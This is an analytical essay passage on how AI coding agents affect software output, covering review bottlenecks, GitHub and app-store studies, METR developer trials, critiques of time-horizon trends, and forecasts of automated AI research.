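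Data from the analytics company Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, show the same pressure on reviewers (InfoQ, 2026). Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer. Raw comparisons like these can mislead about cause, so the 21% is weaker evidence on finished work than Chen and Stratton's estimate.

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI changes how fast engineers produce drafts and how good those drafts are. A draft becomes finished software only after review, and worse drafts need more review. Faster drafting therefore raises output only while reviewers can keep up.

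These invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. Reviewers spend 30 minutes on each draft and another 30 minutes on each draft they return. Before agents, a team writes 100 drafts a week and reviewers return 20% of them. With agents, the team writes 123 and reviewers return 40%.

| Invented example | Before agents | With agents, same review time | With agents, more review time |
|---|---|---|---|
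| Drafts written per week | 100 | 123 | 123 |
| Share sent back | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Review time per draft | 36 minutes | 42 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Reviewers' time per week | 60 hours | 60 hours | 70 hours |
| Changes finished | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Drafts left waiting | 0 | 37 | 23 |

If the reviewers work the same hours as before, they finish fewer changes because each one takes them longer. They need ten more hours a week to get back to 100 changes. Meanwhile, the team's pull request count is up 23%.

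Pipeline Mag concludes that extra reviewers or an AI reviewer might treat the wrong cause if the problem is poor drafts. The example suggests that better drafts or an AI reviewer would help. If drafts improved so that only 20% were sent back, 70 hours of review would finish 117 changes. If an AI reviewer instead cut the first look from 30 minutes to 15, the same 70 hours would cover all 123 drafts. That saving depends on the AI reviewer catching real faults without raising many false alarms, which agents don't yet do reliably.

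### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share code. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used its Copilot tools. The study covers three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; "sync" agents, which carry out a task while the developer watches; and "async" agents, which work on a task unattended and then submit a pull request.

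The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had never visibly adopted it and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. It used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. It then measured how each developer's weekly output changed from their average over the 11 weeks before adoption. Its preferred figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had passed.

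| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

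The last column shows the paper's headline figures, which are increases of 180% in coding activity, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Coding activity is measured in commits. Projects are the different repositories a developer contributed to in a week, so they include unfinished ones. A release is a packaged version of a program, with a version number and a list of changes. It is the closest of these measures to finished software, though a release can contain a single small fix.

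The 180% gain in commits adds the effect of autocomplete on people who adopted it in 2022 to the effects of agents on people who adopted them in 2025, so no single group of developers had that gain. Demirer and colleagues also left async agents out of the release figure, because such agents can't publish a release themselves. Without async agents, the gain in commits is 145%. Comparing the 30% gain in releases with that figure is fairer, and gives a pass-through of about 21%.

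The average release figure for sync agents combines tools with widely different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, while Demirer and colleagues found no clear change among adopters of OpenAI's Codex or of Copilot's sync agent. These groups may differ in skill or in the kind of projects they work on, so the results don't show that Claude Code is a better tool. The release figures cover only people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a small minority of the sample.

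The 179% gain in commits is far above Chen and Stratton's 20%, for several reasons. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who didn't use the agents their firm had bought, and estimated the effect of agents on its own. Demirer and colleagues measured individual users and averaged their percentage gains with equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three raises that average more than someone who goes from 20 to 30. The effect of sync agents was 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active quarter, who are probably more like engineers at software firms.

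People might also adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, although Docker may itself make developers more productive. Even if busy periods explained a gain as large as Docker's, most of the 109% gain for sync agents would remain.

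### What unlimited code would be worth

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how much of a gain survives each step from lines of code to releases. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor

G = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on the stage before it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for missing human effort. If σ is very small, the next stage hardly grows unless people put in more effort too. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The formula can then predict each stage from the one before, and what would happen if writing code took no time.

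| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | Unlimited code, from the formula | Sync agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% | +65% |
| Repositories | +14% | +13% | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% | +20% |

According to the formula, autocomplete already achieved nearly everything that faster code-writing alone could, and unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Brooks's argument puts the same kind of ceiling on faster coding, and the formula applies it to one stage after another.

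Sync agents exceeded the ceiling at every stage, so they must have helped with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues agree, noting that agents can read files, summarise changes and find relevant context. They expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI tools take over later stages. But they call their model highly stylised and say it gives only suggestive evidence. It treats every stage as equally dependent on people and ignores the possibility that developers will use the time they save to do more review.

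### More apps with the same total use

Because released software may go unused, Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces and measured how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months. For the Apple App Store, they used the number of user ratings because Apple doesn't publish downloads.

The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. In Google's Play Store, the number fell for years to about 42,000 a month, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions more than doubled, from 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no increase.

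Total use of the new apps did not rise in any of the marketplaces, and the share that almost nobody used went up. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are mostly not reaching users.

Their figures are also compatible with a somewhat more favourable result. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%. If the number of new apps grew by more than half in the same period, then more new apps reached ten ratings than before, even though total use was flat. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people have a fixed amount of time and attention for apps.

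App stores are also a poor guide to software like the clinic's. A booking system that one clinic uses every day would have very few downloads but could still be worth a great deal to it. The study doesn't cover software that businesses build for themselves, where finding out what the client needs matters most.

### METR's trials of individual developers

Neither group of economists could decide who used AI, but METR controlled its use in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, told Fortune that developers spent a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code to make it fit the project.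 Others lost time writing prompts or waiting for results.

That trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools are much better. METR started a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

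METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to two hours each but doesn't help with the rest. AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 68, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no time savings.

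Time also became harder to measure because some developers worked on a second task while an agent did the first, which made the hours they reported for each task unreliable. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models probably speed developers up, but that this kind of trial could no longer reliably measure by how much.

The first trial still shows that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to distrust surveys on the subject. The second can't show how much finished software firms get, because a task completed sooner may only reach the review queue sooner.

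### Why finished software lags behind code

Both studies found that gains shrank at the stages where people decide whether code is good enough to use. Sceptics can read this as a lasting need for human judgement, but people still make that decision at the firms studied, so the studies can't show what would happen without it. Jellyfish's data provide little evidence about running the whole process without an engineer. According to Platform Engineering (2026), no company in the data lets agents put code into use without human review. At the median company, agents working on their own opened only about 1% of pull requests, compared with about 10% at companies in the 90th percentile.

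Organisations may also be slow to adapt. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer, whom Chen and Stratton interviewed, about a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at the junior's work about once a week. Writing code faster would not have shortened that wait. A team can change such a rule quickly, but it may take much longer to decide to do so. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of the study, suggests that companies often limit AI to low-risk work such as minor bugs, and that engineers may spend the time they save on extra testing or tidying old code. A count of new features would miss the benefits of that extra work.

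Stricter approval rules could also slow reviews. Pipeline Mag mentions that firms tightened their rules after outages, which could account for some of the extra review. This explanation is separate from agents writing poor drafts only if the outages had other causes. If agents' code caused them, the stricter rules are one way poor drafts reduce output.

The data may be too old. The data in Chen and Stratton's August version end in March 2026, and the developers Demirer and colleagues studied had adopted their tools by December 2025. Claude Code's effect on its earliest users' commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that better models matter more than practice with the tool. Nobody yet knows whether releases rose with those commits.

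Newer data weaken this explanation a little. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a revised version of Chen and Stratton's paper from 14 November, with data to August 2026 on 445 million events from 655 firms. Woodruff had argued that developers can't read code as fast as AI now produces it, and says the new version supports that argument. The review bottleneck therefore apparently persisted through five more months in which agents were improving quickly. The new data do not cover the models released in the autumn.

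Each explanation probably accounts for some of the gap. Slow organisations and old data both seem likely to matter, because firms have had capable agents for little more than a year and many still have approval rules written for human programmers. The case for a permanent human bottleneck is weaker, since sync agents have already helped with later stages of development than autocomplete could.

Later data could help to separate them.

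| Pattern in later data | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Finished work rises within weeks of a stronger model's release, at new and old adopters alike | Earlier models were the limit |
| Firms that adopted early finish more than recent adopters that use the same models | Organisations need time to adapt |
| Reviews of human-written changes slow as much as reviews of agents' changes in the same firm | Stricter rules or overloaded reviewers, not poor drafts |
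| Reviewers keep sending back the same share of agents' changes, however strong the model | Agents still lack something that reviewers know |
| Reviews become quick, but firms still don't finish more | The limit lies elsewhere, perhaps in deciding what to build |

A trial within one company would give a clearer answer than any of these patterns. The company could let agents deploy a random half of its low-risk changes without human review, keep reviewing the other half, and count the faults in both groups over six months. If the counts were about equal, much of the review queue would exist out of habit.

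Neither study measured the work that comes before coding. A Jira issue exists only after someone has decided what to build, so a firm whose managers write 100 issues a month can't resolve 130 for long, however fast its agents and reviewers are. To find out whether this limits output, researchers would need to record when a client first asked for something, when someone turned the request into an issue, and how often the client returned finished work because it solved the wrong problem.

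## Trends over time and forecasts

Most predictions about future agents start from the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually half. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported for METR that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

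### How METR computes a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish it as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. METR uses expert estimates for tasks that have no reliable human times.

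An agent then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1 would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

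The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the odds on a single task can be far from even. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

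This limits how much retrying can help. If attempts were independent, four tries with a 50% chance of success each would produce at least one success 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). With GPT-5's pattern, no number of tries would raise the chance of at least one success much above two-thirds. Someone would also have to recognise which attempt had succeeded.

### From 27 hours to a working year

If the trend continues, the number of months until the horizon reaches a target length is

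months = 3.6 × log₂(target ÷ 27)

METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the present horizon. Reaching it would take 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months, until around September 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, until autumn 2028.

The dates depend far more on the doubling time than on today's exact horizon.

| Assumption | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
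|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter, same doubling time | 14 | 27 |
| True horizon ten times shorter, same doubling time | 21 | 34 |
| 27 hours now, doubling every 7 months | 18 | 43 |

In 2025, METR estimated the horizon's long-run doubling time at seven months. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors still stood by its extrapolation that the horizon would reach a working month in 2030 (METR, 2026). At November's rate, the horizon would reach that length more than two years earlier.

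An engineer might well need a month to build the clinic's booking system, but that doesn't mean an agent could do the job next September. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with full instructions and have answers that a program can check. None involves a conversation with a person over several turns, though the engineer would spend many of their hours at the clinic in such conversations. According to the January note, there is therefore no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback a manager normally gives.

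Half of the attempts would also fail. The same author notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Doubling the horizon may halve how often an agent needs help, but it doesn't halve the work left for people, because the agent's failures will probably be more complex and take longer to sort out.

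METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much business software consists of fairly separate pieces. An agent with a time horizon of a day or two could therefore build most of a system that takes a person months, provided someone has divided up the work and the pieces fit together.

### How reliable the trend is

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's estimates of how long its tasks take humans are much too high. The people METR hired had little background in the projects they worked on, and METR paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's own engineers, working on problems from their own codebase, were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR hired.

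If METR's recorded task times are all too long by the same factor, agents will reach a given task length later, but the growth rate doesn't change. A tenfold error delays the dates by 3.3 doublings, or 12 months. Witkin replies that the errors may be larger for long tasks than for short ones, which would also distort the growth rate. Suppose METR records a rise in task length from 1 hour to 27 hours, or 4.8 doublings, but people who knew the work well would need only a fifth of the recorded time on the longest tasks. The true rise would then be from 1 hour to 5.4 hours, or 2.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be about twice as long.

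ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this by redoing METR's analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. So Witkin is right to distrust the hours, but goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about progress.

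Doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily with each doubling outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models are now well past 30 minutes, so the small rise in difficulty below that point can't explain their recent progress.

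Another criticism is that METR's measure understates progress. People fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed success rate of 50% or 80% becomes a harder standard, relative to human performance, as tasks lengthen. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares models with human success rates and finds that time horizons double every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period. This comparison matters to a clinic because the engineer it would otherwise rely on also fails sometimes. But METR puts little weight on its human failure rates because the people had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

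Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had been raising their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, which they can't continue once it takes a large share of their computing. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November, when METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year. The reasoning behind the prediction still holds, and the slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

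AI progress has sped up mostly on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong signs of acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The trend stayed straight on the fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. METR's few tests of judgement can't yet settle the question.

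### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

When OpenAI's researchers delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% of them in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November post with these results, also shows that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

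The spread fits the argument that agents do best where results are easy to check. An agent monitoring a training run can see whether the run has stalled. Code that serves models has to fit a large existing system and stay fast under load, and a mistake may not show up until users arrive. The clinic's software is more like the serving code, though on a far smaller scale.

Researchers at OpenAI are somewhat like clients of its agents, since they write the requests and may leave things out. But they are unusually good clients, because they know how agents behave, can tell whether the result is right, and choose which tasks to delegate. Their choice of tasks could make progress look faster than it was if they learn to delegate what agents do well, or slower if they delegate harder tasks as agents improve.

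### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), argues that data like OpenAI's contradict the popular extrapolations. At 80% success, the horizon was about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and about 9 minutes on Google's. An extrapolation of METR's chart gave 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When Naam used the same models on both sides of each comparison, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast.

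The 26.7 hours was converted from scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR horizon; METR did not measure it. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours at 50% success, so the 80% figure must be well below that. On a curve with *k* = 1, the 80% figure would be a quarter of 27 hours, or 6.75 hours. That is 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's ratio for matched models. Much of the ratio of 133 probably comes from the conversion.

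Measuring at 80% success also widens the gap between the METR and OpenAI figures. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same type of curve, 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours imply *k* ≈ 0.57 and a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is then 12 times longer, compared with 34 times at 80%. Success on real tasks falls slowly as they get longer, probably because even short ones can fail for other reasons, such as an unclear request or a missing password. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible as given, an agent would have to finish 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam, who has published a reply.

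*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. A tenfold correction would cut the 6.75-hour horizon to about 40 minutes, only three or four times OpenAI's figure.

Naam's claim about slow growth is harder to square with OpenAI's other numbers. On the curve above, the odds of success on a task are

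P / (1 − P) = (h/t)^k

For three-hour tasks, the odds of success rose from 0.30 in March (23 successes to 77 failures) to 0.85 in October. With *k* = 1, the 50% horizon rose from 0.9 hours to 2.6, doubling about every 4.6 months. With *k* = 0.57, it doubled about every 2.6 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two. These are rough estimates from two published percentages, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but they provide no evidence that agents improved more slowly on OpenAI's longer tasks than on METR's.

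Both findings could be true if agents are getting better at long tasks but keep failing at short ones for reasons unrelated to length. That would frustrate a clinic, which needs small changes to work nearly every time.

So Naam is right that the extrapolations overstate present ability in real work, but the evidence for a slower pace is weaker. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubles every 3.6 months, a twelvefold gap is about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months. Starting from 2.3 hours, the horizon would then reach a working month in the second half of 2028 instead of September 2027.

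### What the forecasters predict

Forecasts of automation differ by decades, partly because they use different endpoints. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *AI 2027* scenario imagined AI taking over its own development by 2027. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported progress towards the company's goal for automated research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) polled AI experts and people with strong forecasting records.

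| Who and when | What has to happen | Date given | Does it include finding out what a client needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 trend, restated January 2026 | AI succeeds on half of month-long checkable tasks | 2030 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down | No, only judgement about research |
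| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Yes |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 | No, people set the priorities |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century | Yes |

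The panel's condition is strict, because the date depends on the last occupation to meet it. Its members also answered before the autumn's models came out and before METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that most influenced Lifland and colleagues. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

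Outsiders can't check most of the basis for METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the model Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The acceleration appears once the chart includes unreleased models.

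Lifland and colleagues project when AI will replace human researchers. Extending recent gains in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff report about their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to histories that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods share many of the same inputs, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

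Research taste is a form of judgement, so this forecast covers more than longer checkable tasks. But an AI company already knows its goal and can measure whether a new model scores better, whereas the clinic's manager has no such score. Lifland and colleagues get from automated AI research to automated requirements work by relying on the automated researchers to produce AI that beats experts at nearly everything. That could happen quickly, but the evidence from Anthropic concerns only the start of the process.

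METR (2026) evaluated the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release and found a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI says it achieved a "research intern" by September 2026, but by this it means an AI that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas to pursue and which results to believe.

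### Amodei's forecast for software engineers

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most, and maybe all, of what software engineers do from end to end. That window opened in July 2026 and will soon close, in January 2027. Unlike METR's trend, the forecast plainly covers the judgement-heavy steps, because "end to end" includes everything from the client's first request to software in use.

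If Amodei's forecast was about writing code, it has held up well at the companies that have gone furthest with agents, such as the OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand. If it was about engineers' whole job, it looks likely to be wrong. In October, agents at OpenAI were still failing more than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks, and no firm in Jellyfish's data let agents deploy code without human review.

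Amodei could fairly answer that firms adopt tools more slowly than models improve, and that the forecast was about what models can do. In *SWE-Clar*, the closest test of that claim, GPT-6 Astra delivered 67 of 100 freelance jobs. That is "most" by a simple count, though the test covered only jobs that a computer could check. At Anthropic, progress seems to be running about a year behind the earliest date in the forecast. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's automation data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year.
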